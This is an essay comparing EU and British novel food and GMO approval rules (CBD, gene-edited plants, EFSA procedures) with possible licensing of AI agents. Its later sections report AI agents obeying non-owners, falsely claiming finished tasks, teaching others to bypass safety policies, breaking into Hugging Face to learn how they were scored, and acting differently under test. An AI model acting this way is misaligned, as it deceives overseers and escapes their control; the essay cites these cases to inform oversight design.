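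Europe probably did lose some research, and a survey of plant breeders gives better evidence of this. *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques* (Jorasch, 2020) reports answers from 62 companies, collected by the seed industry body Euroseeds between January and May 2020. About 40 per cent of small and medium-sized companies, and 33 per cent of large ones, had stopped or reduced their research on new breeding techniques after the Court of Justice's 2018 ruling. This survey is the source of the widely repeated claim that over a third of firms cut research.

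Only about six of the 62 companies were large, so the 33 per cent represents two companies. Jorasch works for Euroseeds, which ran the survey to supply evidence for the Commission's review of the law, and the companies had an interest in the answer. They also judged the effect themselves, with no comparison group. The response rate was high, though, at more than 90 per cent of Euroseeds' direct members involved in breeding research. About half of the small and medium-sized companies kept at least some of their projects at the same level, partly because they could use gene editing to find out what a gene does without needing approval to sell a plant.

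The survey measured how companies reacted to a change in the regulatory status of edited plants, so they were comparing it with a Europe that treated those plants like ordinary ones. It can't show how much research a faster approval process would have saved. Many companies said cost and long timelines deterred them, but they also named labelling and political uncertainty, which would remain if EFSA worked twice as fast.

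### What assessment has caught

Le Bloch and colleagues found that 79 of EFSA's 91 published opinions on novel foods were favourable. They suggest that the process may be too burdensome when so many foods pass. But 8 of the 12 unfavourable opinions were over safety, or about one in eleven of all the opinions. Three others were due to poor applications, and one was because EFSA could not identify the food's source.

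Even eight may be too low, because the study left out withdrawn applications, and companies that expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw. The count also excludes foods that passed only after the company lowered the dose or accepted a warning label, and foods whose makers never applied because they expected to fail. No one knows how many people the eight refused foods would have harmed. An authority refuses a food when the evidence doesn't establish that it is safe, even if nothing shows that it is dangerous.

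The pause on cannabidiol (CBD), a compound from the cannabis plant, illustrates the difference. Citeline's *EU CBD Novel Food Applications On Hold As EFSA Considers Health Risks* reports that EFSA stopped the clock on all 19 applications because the research left gaps about liver damage, digestive problems and effects on pregnancy. EFSA had found that nobody knew whether CBD in food was harmful, although 19 applicants had been ready to sell it.

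Phillips and Williams conclude that regulators anywhere have explicitly rejected few if any GM crops on health or environmental grounds, and Storer and colleagues add that GM crops have caused no substantiated harm in nearly three decades of commercial use. The industry infers that regulators ask for too much. That inference is reasonable for familiar traits that authorities have reviewed dozens of times, but weaker for new ones, because the prospect of a review also affects which products companies bring forward. In the 1990s Pioneer put a Brazil nut protein into soya beans to improve animal feed, then dropped the beans when people with nut allergies reacted in allergen tests. Pioneer never asked regulators for a decision, so the beans appear in no list of refusals.

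### Attempts to speed up approval

EFSA's director, Nikolaus Kriz, has made speed a priority. EFSA's *8th Registered Stakeholder Forum report* (2025) summarises his position: "Being slow does not automatically mean being safe". The figures on pauses support him, because nobody is examining the food while EFSA waits for a company to find a missing certificate.

Kriz wants to work with applicants before they submit, so that EFSA rarely has to pause an assessment. EFSA's *Update on Speed of Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the agency has offered more support since 2025. It also reports fewer pauses and faster assessments for food enzymes after EFSA clarified its guidance, but food enzymes come under a different law. It is uncertain whether assessments of novel foods will improve as much, because these foods range from oils to insects and one set of instructions fits them less well. EFSA's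 advice before submission also does not bind the scientists who later assess the application, so a company can follow it and still face questions.

Another idea is the regulatory sandbox, in which an authority relaxes some rules for a limited time so that companies can test a product under supervision. For novel foods this usually means letting volunteers taste something that is not yet authorised, such as cultivated meat. *Regulatory Sandboxes for Novel Foods* (Molitorisová and Purnhagen, 2025) finds that neither the Commission nor EFSA has a mandate to set one up under current law. Member states can try, but if each sets its own terms, companies may go to the most lenient country. The Commission's proposal for an EU Biotech Act includes sandboxes, but not for novel foods.

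That exclusion probably delays companies less than its critics fear. Molitorisová and Purnhagen explain that a tasting sandbox mainly helps a company develop its product, and that the organisers should already be able to assume the food is safe. The sandbox would produce little of the evidence EFSA asks for, so the company would face the same assessment afterwards.

Britain's sandbox is meant to deal with missing data. In 2025 the Food Standards Agency began working with eight makers of cell-cultivated products to establish what evidence an assessment needs, and it aimed to complete two full assessments within two years. If this works, later applicants should submit better files and wait less. But the companies in the sandbox get the regulator's attention first and will have helped shape the requirements their competitors must meet.

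Britain has also cut its queue by removing work. Since April 2025, companies have no longer had to renew authorisations for GM food and feed, feed additives and smoke flavourings every ten years. Ministers' decisions now take effect through a public register instead of new legislation each time. Ending renewals gives scientists more time to assess new products, but it also removes the only scheduled review of what researchers have learned since the first approval. The agency can still review a product whenever new evidence appears, but it has to notice the evidence itself.

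## Moving products into and out of a regulated class

When Britain stopped renewing old authorisations, it shortened the queue, but every new product still needed approval once. A legislature can go further and remove a whole kind of product from the class that needs approval, as the European Union has done for many gene-edited plants. Cannabidiol (CBD), the cannabis compound whose applications EFSA paused, moved in the opposite direction. Shops were already selling it when officials made clear, without any new law, that it needed approval. This change affected more products on sale than the EU's change for gene-edited plants.

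### Ten years to change a definition

The Court of Justice ruled on 25 July 2018 that gene-edited plants needed full approval as GMOs. In November 2019 the member states' governments asked the Commission to study the consequences. Its 2021 study concluded that the GMO rules did not suit these plants, because the rules could require too much evidence and inspectors could not always enforce them. The Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, and Parliament and the governments negotiated it for almost three years.

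The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products*, dated 17 June 2026. Its main rules apply from July 2028, two years after it enters into force, so the EU will have taken ten years to reverse much of the effect of one judgment.

The regulation covers NGT plants, which are made by targeted changes to their own DNA or by adding DNA from plants they could be crossed with. Animals, fungi and microbes stay under the old rules because legislators thought scientists knew less about editing them. The regulation exempts NGT plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding (category 1) from GMO law. All other NGT plants (category 2) still need approval, but the evidence requirements are more flexible.

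### The criteria of equivalence

Annex I sets the boundary between the two categories. A plant counts as equivalent to a conventional one if its changes meet these conditions:

- **Targeted mutagenesis** (changes at chosen points in the plant's DNA). Each change may replace or insert no more than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, or delete any number of them. No protein-coding sequence may have more than three such changes, but changes in introns (stretches that the cell cuts out before making a protein) and in regulatory sequences do not count towards the three.
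- **Cisgenesis** (adding DNA from the breeders' gene pool). The breeder may insert a continuous sequence from that pool, replace some of the plant's DNA with one, or invert or move a continuous stretch of the plant's own DNA. The result must either be a combination of sequences that already occurs in the pool or leave the plant's own genes uninterrupted.
- **Both techniques together.** The plant may have no more than 20 changes per monoploid genome, meaning per copy of its basic set of chromosomes.

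The gene pool includes every species that can be crossed with the plant, even if the cross needs laboratory help such as rescuing an embryo that would otherwise die. Barley has two copies of its basic chromosome set, so its limit is 40 changes. Potatoes have four copies and bread wheat has six, so their limits are 80 and 120.

Annex II excludes plants from category 1, however small the change, if the breeder intended them to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. According to the regulation's introduction, badly managed herbicide-tolerant crops can lead to resistant weeds and heavier spraying, and insecticidal plants can harm pollinators.

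This only partly brings a product-based test into a technique-based law. According to the introduction, the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", yet canola that became tolerant after chemical treatment of its seeds remains exempt from GMO law. The word "known" is also odd, because a plant that makes an insecticide nobody has described before can qualify for category 1 if it meets the other criteria, although scientists would have less evidence about that substance than about a familiar one.

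### Verification in eleven weeks

European developers will need an official declaration, whereas the SECURE rule let American developers exempt their own plants. Before a field trial, a European developer sends the national authority the plant's DNA sequence information, evidence that no foreign DNA remains, and a statement that it did not intend either of the excluded traits. It must also list any patents on the plant that it knows of, but nobody checks the list.

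Article 6 gives the authority 30 working days to report on whether the plant meets the criteria. The Commission and other member states then have 20 days to object. If nobody objects, the authority issues its decision within another 10 working days, and the whole procedure takes about 11 weeks. If somebody objects, the Commission consults EFSA and has 45 working days after the objection period to prepare a decision, which brings the total to about 18 weeks. A company that plans no field trials in the EU applies to EFSA instead. EFSA has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission has another 30 to prepare a decision.

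These time limits are more believable than those for novel foods. If information is missing, the authority rejects the request within 30 working days instead of pausing the clock. The authority also has much less to decide, because verification involves no risk assessment. It rules on a plant's status by counting and comparing DNA changes. Where the Commission decides, the committee of national representatives only advises it, so a split vote cannot hold up a plant as it held up maize 1507.

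The declaration also covers the plant's conventionally bred descendants, which stay in category 1 without a new request even if the breeder crossed two declared plants. A breeder could therefore cross two barleys with 30 different changes each and select a descendant with all 60, which is over the limit of 40. If the breeder had made the same 60 changes by editing, the plant would be in category 2. Legislators accepted this because breeders have always combined mutations by crossing. But a plant's status still depends partly on how it was made, which the new criteria were supposed to make less important.

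Category 1 plants are still subject to ordinary seed and food laws. Food from a category 1 plant counts as a novel food if its composition has changed enough to affect nutrition or the level of undesirable substances. Organic farmers may not use these plants, though accidental traces do not break the organic rules.

The Commission can revise the Annex I criteria without a new law. Under Article 5(3), it must first publish a report, with an up-to-date review of the scientific literature, showing that the criteria no longer reflect what nature or conventional breeding can produce. The report must also show that plants meeting the revised criteria would still resemble conventional plants in their genetic changes and potential risks. This power does not extend to the two excluded traits, but it is much wider than the Commission's power to revise the definition of a novel food.

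### The dispute over the number of changes

Critics call the limit on the number of changes arbitrary, and its history partly supports them. The Commission's 2023 proposal allowed 20 changes per plant in any species. The final regulation allows 20 per copy of the genome, which is six times as many for bread wheat. Legislators sensibly wanted the limit to reflect the complexity of plant genomes, but they did not base the increase on new evidence about the risks of wheat.

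The French food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, made a more basic objection in December 2023. It found the scientific basis for the proposed limits unclear and pointed out that they cover changes in DNA but not the effects of those changes on the plant. Changing one DNA letter can make a plant survive a weedkiller, while dozens of changes elsewhere may have no visible effect. Inserting twenty letters is enough to code for six amino acids, the building blocks of a protein.

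Low-gluten wheat shows how much editing can change a plant within the limit. In 2018 researchers in Spain reported editing bread wheat so that it reacted 85 per cent less with antibodies against gluten. In one line they had altered 35 of the 45 genes they had identified for one family of gluten proteins. Even if each alteration counts twice because the plant inherits it from both parents, the total is 70, below wheat's limit of 120. A conventional breeder would find it extremely hard to alter so many related genes at once.

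EFSA defended the criteria in July 2024. It concluded that plants with these types and numbers of changes already exist because of natural mutation or random mutagenesis, so it was justified to treat category 1 plants as equivalent to conventionally bred plants in both their genetic changes and their potential risks. Random mutagenesis produces far more changes than the limit permits. Researchers who sequenced chemically treated bread wheat in 2017 found an average of more than 5,000 mutations per line in the protein-coding regions alone.

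That comparison rebuts the charge that 20 is too generous, but it is a weaker reply to ANSES. Most of the 5,000 random mutations affect only one of wheat's six copies of a gene, and the other copies often hide the effect. Editing tools can change all six copies at once. The count is therefore a poor predictor of how different the plant will be, and a limit ten times higher or lower would probably be about as good a guide to risk.

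Having DNA equivalent to that of a conventionally bred plant is a reason to exempt an edited plant from assessment only if conventionally bred plants are safe enough to need none. The American court vacated the SECURE rule partly because APHIS failed to defend that assumption, whereas EFSA has at least argued for it. EFSA's case is strong for an edit that copies a mutation already found in the crop, and weaker for a large set of edits that breeding could produce in theory but never has.

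This dispute matters because the exemption is large. Scientists at Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation applied the 2023 proposal to plants then moving towards the market and estimated that 94 per cent of the affected plants would be in category 1. The final share will probably be lower, because legislators later excluded from that category plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances.

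England's Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 avoids an arbitrary numerical limit. A plant qualifies for lighter rules if traditional processes could have produced every feature of its genome that came from the editing. Officials and their scientific advisers must therefore judge what a breeder could have achieved, whereas a developer in the EU can count the changes before spending money on an application.

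### Policing a boundary that tests cannot see

The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can distinguish a gene-edited product from a natural or conventionally bred one with the same DNA sequence. This difficulty was one of the Commission's reasons for changing the law.

The exemption removes most of the problem for category 1 plants, because their developers have less to gain from hiding an edit. The remaining checks rely on paperwork. The Commission will keep a public database of declared plants, and anyone who passes on seed or other breeding material from them must label it "NGT-1" with an identification number. Foods such as bread will not carry the label. National inspectors can compare a seed company's records with the database.

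Paperwork works less well for the plants that stay in category 2. Applicants must still supply a detection method, but if the change is not specific to their plant, they can ask for looser performance requirements. A company with an edited herbicide-tolerant canola has a strong reason to claim that the tolerance came from chemical treatment, because the plant would then avoid the approval process. An inspector would need the company's laboratory notebooks or a former employee to prove otherwise. Patents may help a little, since a company must describe how it made an edited plant in order to patent it.

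Imports are even harder to check. The regulation applies equally to foreign plants, but a grain exporter in a country that doesn't regulate edited crops may have no record of which ones it has bought. The Commission cannot inspect every farm that supplies a shipload of soya beans.

### How CBD became a novel food

By the mid-2010s, European shops were selling CBD, a hemp compound that does not cause a high, in oils, capsules and sweets. The Commission's non-binding Novel Food Status Catalogue originally treated a hemp extract as novel only if it contained more CBD than the plant it came from. In January 2019, a revised entry classed all hemp extracts containing cannabinoids (the family of compounds that includes CBD) as novel, along with synthetic cannabinoids and any food with these added. Hemp seeds and ordinary hemp seed oil remained established foods.

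Officials had changed their published reading of the legal definition of a novel food, not the definition itself, but companies that had relied on the old entry now appeared to be selling unauthorised foods. Hemp trade groups replied that Europeans had eaten the plant's leaves and flowers long before 1997. *Risk assessment of cannabidiol (CBD) as a novel food* (2026), an EFSA webinar presentation, includes a question about how the agency could demand more studies when CBD had been widely on sale since 2014. Sales since 2014 don't prove that CBD is safe, and they don't help a company pass the 1997 test.

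Companies began applying for authorisation, but in July 2020 the Commission told them that, in its preliminary view, CBD extracted from the flowering tops of hemp was a narcotic under the 1961 United Nations drug convention. EU food law excludes narcotics from the definition of food, so on this view no novel food application for the extract could succeed. The objection did not apply to synthetic CBD, even though the molecule is the same.

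The Court of Justice settled the question in November 2020 in a case about Kanavape, an electronic cigarette containing CBD from hemp grown in the Czech Republic. French courts had given two of the company's former directors suspended prison sentences because French law allowed only the fibre and seeds of hemp to be used. The Court accepted that a literal reading of the convention might include CBD as a cannabis extract, but held that this would go against the convention's purpose of protecting health, since current science did not show that CBD had psychotropic or harmful effects like those of a drug. The Commission dropped its preliminary view in December and resumed work on the applications.

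### From a halt to two milligrams

After EFSA paused the assessments in June 2022, no applicant supplied the missing data, according to its 2026 presentation. In 2024 the agency decided to re-examine the published research itself, and in February 2026 it set a provisional safe dose.

EFSA started from 90-day animal studies, in which the most consistent effects were on the liver. Its scientists estimated the dose that increased the liver's weight relative to the body by 10 per cent in females, and used the lower end of the statistical range, about 11 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. They divided this by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, by 2 because the studies were short, and by another 2 because CBD might harm other organs at lower doses. Dividing 11 by 400 gives 0.0275 milligrams per kilogram, or about 2 milligrams a day for a 70-kilogram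 adult.

EFSA's *Provisional safe level for cannabidiol as a novel food* applies the dose only to food supplements that are at least 98 per cent pure, contain no nanoparticles, are made by a safe production process and don't damage DNA. The agency could not establish that CBD is safe for people under 25, pregnant or breastfeeding women, or people taking medicines.

By April 2026 EFSA had received more than 200 applications for CBD products and finished assessing three, all with negative opinions. Its first positive opinion followed in September, for a product from Chanelle McCoy UK at up to 2 milligrams a day. *‘Turning point’ for CBD as EFSA publishes first positive safety opinion* (Hancocks, 2026) reports that industry experts doubted such a small dose could sell and questioned whether EFSA had asked this applicant for as much evidence as earlier ones. The Commission and the member states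 still had to decide whether to authorise the product.

In November 2026 the Court of Justice ruled that CBD foods, including those for export, cannot carry the EU's organic label until the Commission authorises them, according to Europa Press' *El TJUE niega el sello 'bio' a productos CBD* (2026). The court thought the label would lead shoppers to believe the foods were approved when they had not passed the necessary checks. Yet unauthorised CBD foods remain easy to buy in much of the EU. At EFSA's webinar, participants asked why, and how the Commission would remove them from the market. National authorities enforce the law, and they have taken quite different approaches.

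### Britain's list of products under review

In February 2020 Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) gave companies until 31 March 2021 to apply for authorisation of CBD products already on sale, and only products linked to a valid application could stay on the market, as Browne Jacobson's *CBD and novel foods regulation* explains. The FSA then published a list of these products for England and Wales.

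Unlike the EU's Union list of novel foods, this Public List does not authorise the products on it. FSA's *CBD novel food applications* (2026) calls the list an interim measure and says the products remain unauthorised novel foods, so listing does not make their sale legal. Listing does make enforcement less likely, because the agency advises local authorities to act first against CBD products that are missing from the list, though each authority decides for itself.

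The list gave companies a reason to apply and gave inspectors a quick way to identify sellers who had not. But a company with a new product had to stay off the market until ministers authorised it, even if the product was identical to a listed one, so the scheme rewarded those who had sold CBD without permission early enough. Shoppers might also take "listed" to mean "approved". People also kept consuming the products while the evidence changed. In 2020 the FSA advised healthy adults to take no more than 70 milligrams a day, and in October 2023 it cut this to 10.

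In September 2026 the FSA recommended that ministers authorise its first three CBD applications, which cover about 3,000 products on the list. The British and European positions then differed in several ways.

| | Britain (FSA) | EU (EFSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional safe amount for an adult | 10 mg a day | About 2 mg a day |
| Minimum age | 18 | 25 |
| Foods | Supplements, and for one application also drinks and confectionery | Supplements only |
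| Positive safety opinions published | 14 | 1 |

The FSA says the agencies used different data but considered the same harms and gaps in the data. Much of the difference may come from how cautious each agency was. Without its last two divisions by 2, EFSA's calculation would have given 7.7 milligrams, fairly close to the British figure. The fivefold difference matters a lot to a company, because a capsule that complies in London could be illegal in Dublin even after both authorities had approved CBD.

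That difference is due to disappear under the November 2026 agreement between Britain and the EU on food and plant rules. The UK Government's *UK-EU SPS agreement* gives 1 March 2028 as the start date, with transitional arrangements in limited areas. The FSA had said that, unless Britain secured an exception, novel foods would need EU authorisation and British authorisations would lapse. Bernard (2026), in *Le Royaume-Uni accorde un sursis aux produits CBD jusqu’en 2029*, reports that some CBD products may stay on sale until October 2029. By then, a product on the original list could have spent almost ten years on the market under an arrangement meant to be temporary.

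The EU's 2003 regulation on GM food let companies keep selling products already on sale if they notified the Commission within six months, and later required them to apply for renewal. Like the transitional rules for whole insects, this protected companies that had obeyed the previous law. Britain's list, by contrast, protected companies whose products had probably been unlawful all along, because removing thousands of products at once seemed impractical.

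### Changing the AI Act's list of uses

The AI Act also has a procedure for moving products between classes. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, or change one already there. The use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, such as employment or migration, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission has to weigh 11 factors, including how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, what harm it has already caused, and whether its results are easy to reverse.

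To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. The second condition is hard to meet because removal frees providers from the high-risk duties, which lowers protection unless those duties achieved little or another law has the same effect. Adding a use has no equivalent obstacle, so the list is more likely to grow than to shrink. Parliament or the member states' governments can block either change.

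Article 7 requires a judgement about risk, whereas Article 5(3) of the plant regulation requires a finding about which kinds of DNA change occur in nature or conventional breeding. The plant question is narrower and easier to answer from published research. The AI question is closer to what people worry about, but two experts could reasonably weigh the 11 factors differently.

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 7 by early December 2026. It has had little experience to base a change on, since the duties for the listed uses do not apply until December 2027. It also cannot use the article to add a ninth area. For example, if agents that manage personal investments caused serious losses and fitted none of the eight areas, Parliament and the governments would have to amend the Act to list that use. They can act quickly when a deadline is close, as they did with the Digital Omnibus,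 which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the governments finally approved about seven months later.

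## Applying the food and GMO lessons to AI agents

Legislators for both novel foods and GMOs have had to decide how to change the class of regulated products as evidence comes in. Several writers have directly compared gene technology with AI, but they disagree about what lesson to draw.

### Earlier comparisons with gene technology

Andrew Grotto's essay *Genetically Modified Organisms* (2019) presents the history of GM crops as a "precautionary tale" for AI governance. Most scientists and policy elites considered the crops safe, but people widely accepted that some applications raised hard ethical questions, and a few commentators warned of planet-wide catastrophe. The parallel with AI is mostly political. The EU did not authorise maize 1507 even though EFSA gave it a favourable opinion and confirmed that opinion twice, so a scientific finding of safety may not settle an argument about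 an AI agent either. *Go Mobilize* uses the protests against GM crops as a model for AI protest groups, and considers whether similar protests could lead to a US-led pause in AI.

In Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz's *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), a Microsoft podcast, the bioethicist and former FDA adviser Alta Charo draws a lesson about what should trigger regulation from the difference between hazards and risks. Changing the wrong stretch of DNA is a hazard wherever people use gene editing, but the risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm, which vary with the application. The same mistake matters more in a patient, who will carry it for life, than in a laboratory dish. In the 1980s American officials therefore chose to regulate applications under existing laws. Charo sums up the result as "we don't regulate genome editing; we regulate the things that use genome editing". The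 process is also stricter for less familiar products. A new drug needs approval before sale, while most foods made of familiar ingredients can go straight on the market, and the FDA can remove them if a problem appears.

American practice has been messier, since APHIS's plant-pest trigger often depended on how a developer made a plant. Charo also describes gaps between agencies. The FDA and the agriculture department took a while to agree who was responsible for mosquitoes edited so they cannot transmit dengue. An agent that advises a patient on both treatment and insurance could fall between regulators in the same way.

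Daniel Kluttz, who works in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, thinks Charo's approach fits AI. Microsoft's product teams have to report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or harm human rights. Kluttz's office then sets requirements for that use. Microsoft has a commercial interest in regulating uses, since it sells general-purpose AI to customers who decide how to use it. But its internal test also covers foreseeable misuse, so it reaches further than a test based only on the provider's stated purpose.

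Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Charo's written case study, adds that people's reactions to gene editing depended on whether they saw it as a continuation of traditional breeding or a break from it. People may divide over AI agents in the same way. A bank that sees its agent as an updated automated payment system will expect fewer rules than a customer who sees it as a new kind of employee.

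Drawing on Australian experience, Yusoff reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies* (2025). Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 defines gene technology as any technique for modifying genes. It bans "dealings" with GMOs, including making, breeding, supplying or possessing them, unless they fall into one of four categories: licensed, exempt, notifiable low-risk or emergency dealings. An independent regulator assesses the risks and attaches conditions, but never considers how useful or profitable a GMO might be. Someone who acquires a GMO by accident can get a licence for up to 12 months so they can lawfully destroy it.

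Yusoff, who is mainly concerned with AI in healthcare, wants Australia to draw on the EU AI Act's understanding of the technology but add the structural protections of the Gene Technology Act. The argument for an independent assessor applies well to AI agents, because an AI provider, like a food company, has a financial interest in a favourable assessment. The Gene Technology Act's broad ban is harder to adapt. Few people modify genes as a sideline, so Australia can ban the practice by default and exempt the harmless cases. A similar ban on AI agents would require a huge number of exemptions, and most disputes would be about which agents qualified. A regulator that ignored benefits would also have little reason ever to approve a general-purpose agent, since it could never rule out all harm.

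Such comparisons can help even when the technologies differ a lot. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and energy. It found that the analogy gave researchers concepts for analysing strategy, warnings about failed approaches, and room to consider radical proposals, although critics often object that the two fields are too different. Food and GMO law mostly offers warnings, and some apply to agents better than others.

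### An approved agent keeps changing

The Union list describes Nutri'Earth's mealworm powder in enough detail that an inspector could test a bag in 2030 against the entry. An AI agent has no comparable specification. The model's developer may replace the model, the vendor may add tools, the customer may widen the agent's permissions, and the agent may store memories that affect its later behavior. Two copies of an approved agent could therefore behave differently after six months with different customers.

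Gardhouse and colleagues point out that outside companies often build the tools agents use, and that the AI Act treats those companies as neither model providers nor system providers. A travel site that starts letting agents cancel bookings as well as make them changes what an approved agent can do, even though neither the vendor nor the customer has modified the agent.

Agents can also change one another. Nannini and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. The agents had email and memory and could run commands. Some obeyed people who did not own them, some reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies.

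Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This makes sense, because a provider has to detect a change to judge whether it is substantial.

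Under a non-binding threshold set by the Commission, a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model takes on a model provider's duties if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A similar threshold would work badly for agents, because connecting an agent to a company's bank account takes almost no computing power and may matter more than any retraining.

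Under GMO law, a category 1 plant's conventionally bred descendants keep its status. This rule relies on inheritance, but a new AI model may share little with its predecessor except the name. Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test, whereas mealworm powder does not change when it is tested.

### Users choose the use, but software can limit actions

AI agents have the same weakness as StarLink maize, because the people who handle the product after its sale decide how it is used. But an agent's maker can build in restrictions on its use that a maize breeder could not.

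Nannini and colleagues distinguish an instruction from a control. If an agent is instructed not to delete files, the model may ignore the instruction or an attacker may override it. A control would be a connection to the files that has no delete function, so the agent cannot delete anything through it. An agent that summarises email, for example, needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete messages. An authority could attach conditions to these connections and test whether they are met. It could also require logs of what agents do, whereas nobody recorded StarLink kernels going into a grain bin.

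These controls can restrict an agent's actions but not their purpose. An agent allowed to read forty job applications so that it can summarise them can also rank them. Nannini and colleagues also cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that current defences do not stop agents from doing harm while staying within their permissions. Conditions on permissions are therefore suited to preventing harms such as deletion and theft, but a condition that forbids a use, such as hiring, remains nearly as hard to enforce as it was for maize.

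### Sixteen months of progress

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR finds that agents' time horizons, the length of task they complete half the time, double about every 3.6 months. Over the 16 months that EU novel food law allows for a review, that makes:

16 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 4.4 doublings, and 2^4.4 ≈ 22

Agents at the end of the review could therefore complete tasks about 22 times as long as agents at the start could. The longest horizon among public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, which would grow to almost 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The trend may not last that long. From March 2025 to November 2026, the longest horizon rose from about one hour to 27, doubling every 4.2 months, though METR changed the tasks in between. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold over 16 months.

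An agent that can do tasks 22 times as long is not 22 times as dangerous, and the applicant's own agent stays the same if the authority examines a fixed version. Rapid progress causes two other problems. By the time the authority approved an agent, customers could probably get a much better one from a country without the rule. Attackers would also have better agents, so an agent that resisted manipulation when the authority tested it might not resist it at launch. Unlike mealworm powder, an agent can therefore become more dangerous when other companies improve their products.

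A shorter procedure would reduce the problem. EU authorities should take about 11 weeks to verify a gene-edited plant, and task length would grow by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. But they only have to count and compare DNA changes, while an authority assessing an agent's safety would need to run and interpret demanding tests, and may struggle to find the staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, and that its technical specialists earned between $52,000 and $109,000 a year. METR, which studies only some of the risks from agents, offers research engineers $200,000 to $340,000.

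### Harm before release

Novel food law assumes that a product can reach the public only through sale. A company can store an untested powder for years without endangering anyone but its staff. A rule that covered only sales would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation suggests that their main motive was to learn how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation.

GMO law is a better guide here because it covers work before release. According to Yusoff, Australia requires licences for some work inside containment facilities as well as for releases into the environment. Charo writes that at most American universities, a biosafety committee checks planned research with modern biotechnology for dangers the researchers missed. The EU's 2009 directive on the contained use of genetically modified microorganisms sorts laboratory work into four classes of risk. A laboratory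 notifies the authority before it first uses a site. It can then start work of negligible risk, but it needs prior consent for work in the top two classes. A field trial of a GM crop needs its own consent under Directive 2001/18.

AI law is less clear. The AI Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. It examines more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European legal texts and finds that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them. It also reviews the rules for dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, which commonly require risk evaluations and restrict access.

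Stix and colleagues recommend that AI companies test a system for scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share) before using it internally. They also recommend that companies give staff different levels of access and share safety information with selected government agencies. These recommendations are for companies and do not amount to a licensing regime. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, October 2026) similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

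A leading developer runs far too many experiments for an authority to approve each one, but the authority could approve the place where they run, as GMO law partly does. A developer would get consent for a test environment with a given level of isolation, notify the authority of ordinary evaluations there, and ask for permission before giving a highly capable agent access to the internet or to the company's own live systems. A modified microbe may escape through a broken filter, but an AI agent might also look for weaknesses in its isolation, so inspectors would have to test that isolation with agents at least as good at hacking as the ones it has to hold.

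### Design choices that the record supports

Experience with food and GMO regulation supports several design choices for a system that requires approval for AI agents. These choices are inferences, because no country has tried this combination on AI agents, and they do not settle whether governments should require approval at all.

A trigger could combine use with permissions. An agent would need approval if it can act on its results without a person's decision and its vendor either offers it for a listed use or has not effectively excluded that use. It would also need approval, whatever its use, if it had any permission on a short list of dangerous ones, such as the power to change live systems that many people depend on. Nannini and colleagues support this kind of combination, arguing that an agent's legal position depends on its field, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions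 affect. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* similarly proposes required testing before deployment at standard levels of agency, with limits that vary by industry.

The combination would subject advice only to ordinary duties, even though some advice does serious harm. It also needs a strict definition of "a person's decision". For example, if an agent picks five of 40 applicants and the manager reads only those five, the agent has rejected the other 35.

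Companies would also need status rulings that are public and dated. A ruling on an agent should name the version, its tools and its permissions, since the answer may change within a year. As with novel foods, the authority would need a deadline and a duty to hear from other sellers. In 2019, officials disrupted CBD companies by revising a non-binding catalogue entry, so the authority should be bound by its ruling until it publishes a new one with reasons.

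The law should name its exclusions and describe them by features that an inspector can check. The GMO directive's failure to explain the word "mutagenesis" led to eight years of litigation, and an exclusion for "simple assistants" would also end up in court. A better exclusion might cover agents that can only read, show their output only to the person who asked, and have no listed use. Legislators should also say whether the exclusion covers new kinds of agent that meet the description.

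Some criteria will be wrong, so the authority needs power to change them on published evidence. Unlike the Commission under Article 7 of the AI Act, it should be as free to remove a kind of agent as to add one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that licensing criteria in the United States cannot be arbitrary or capricious, but a measure of capability that seems arbitrary now may be well founded within months. The agency would therefore have to review its rules often. It would probably have to publish each change for comment first, though there may be exceptions for military, foreign and emergency matters. The court that vacated the SECURE rule also showed that an agency must address contrary evidence in its own files. Legislators could make revision easier by fixing the purpose of the regime in the statute and leaving the list of permissions and the test scores to the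 agency.

Agents already on sale when the regime began would need transitional status, which should have an end date. Britain's CBD list had a deadline for applications but none for decisions. A fixed date might punish applicants for the authority's delays, so the authority could extend it, but only publicly, with reasons, and for one kind of agent at a time. The status should end earlier if the vendor gives the agent a new dangerous permission, because it would no longer be the same product that was on sale.

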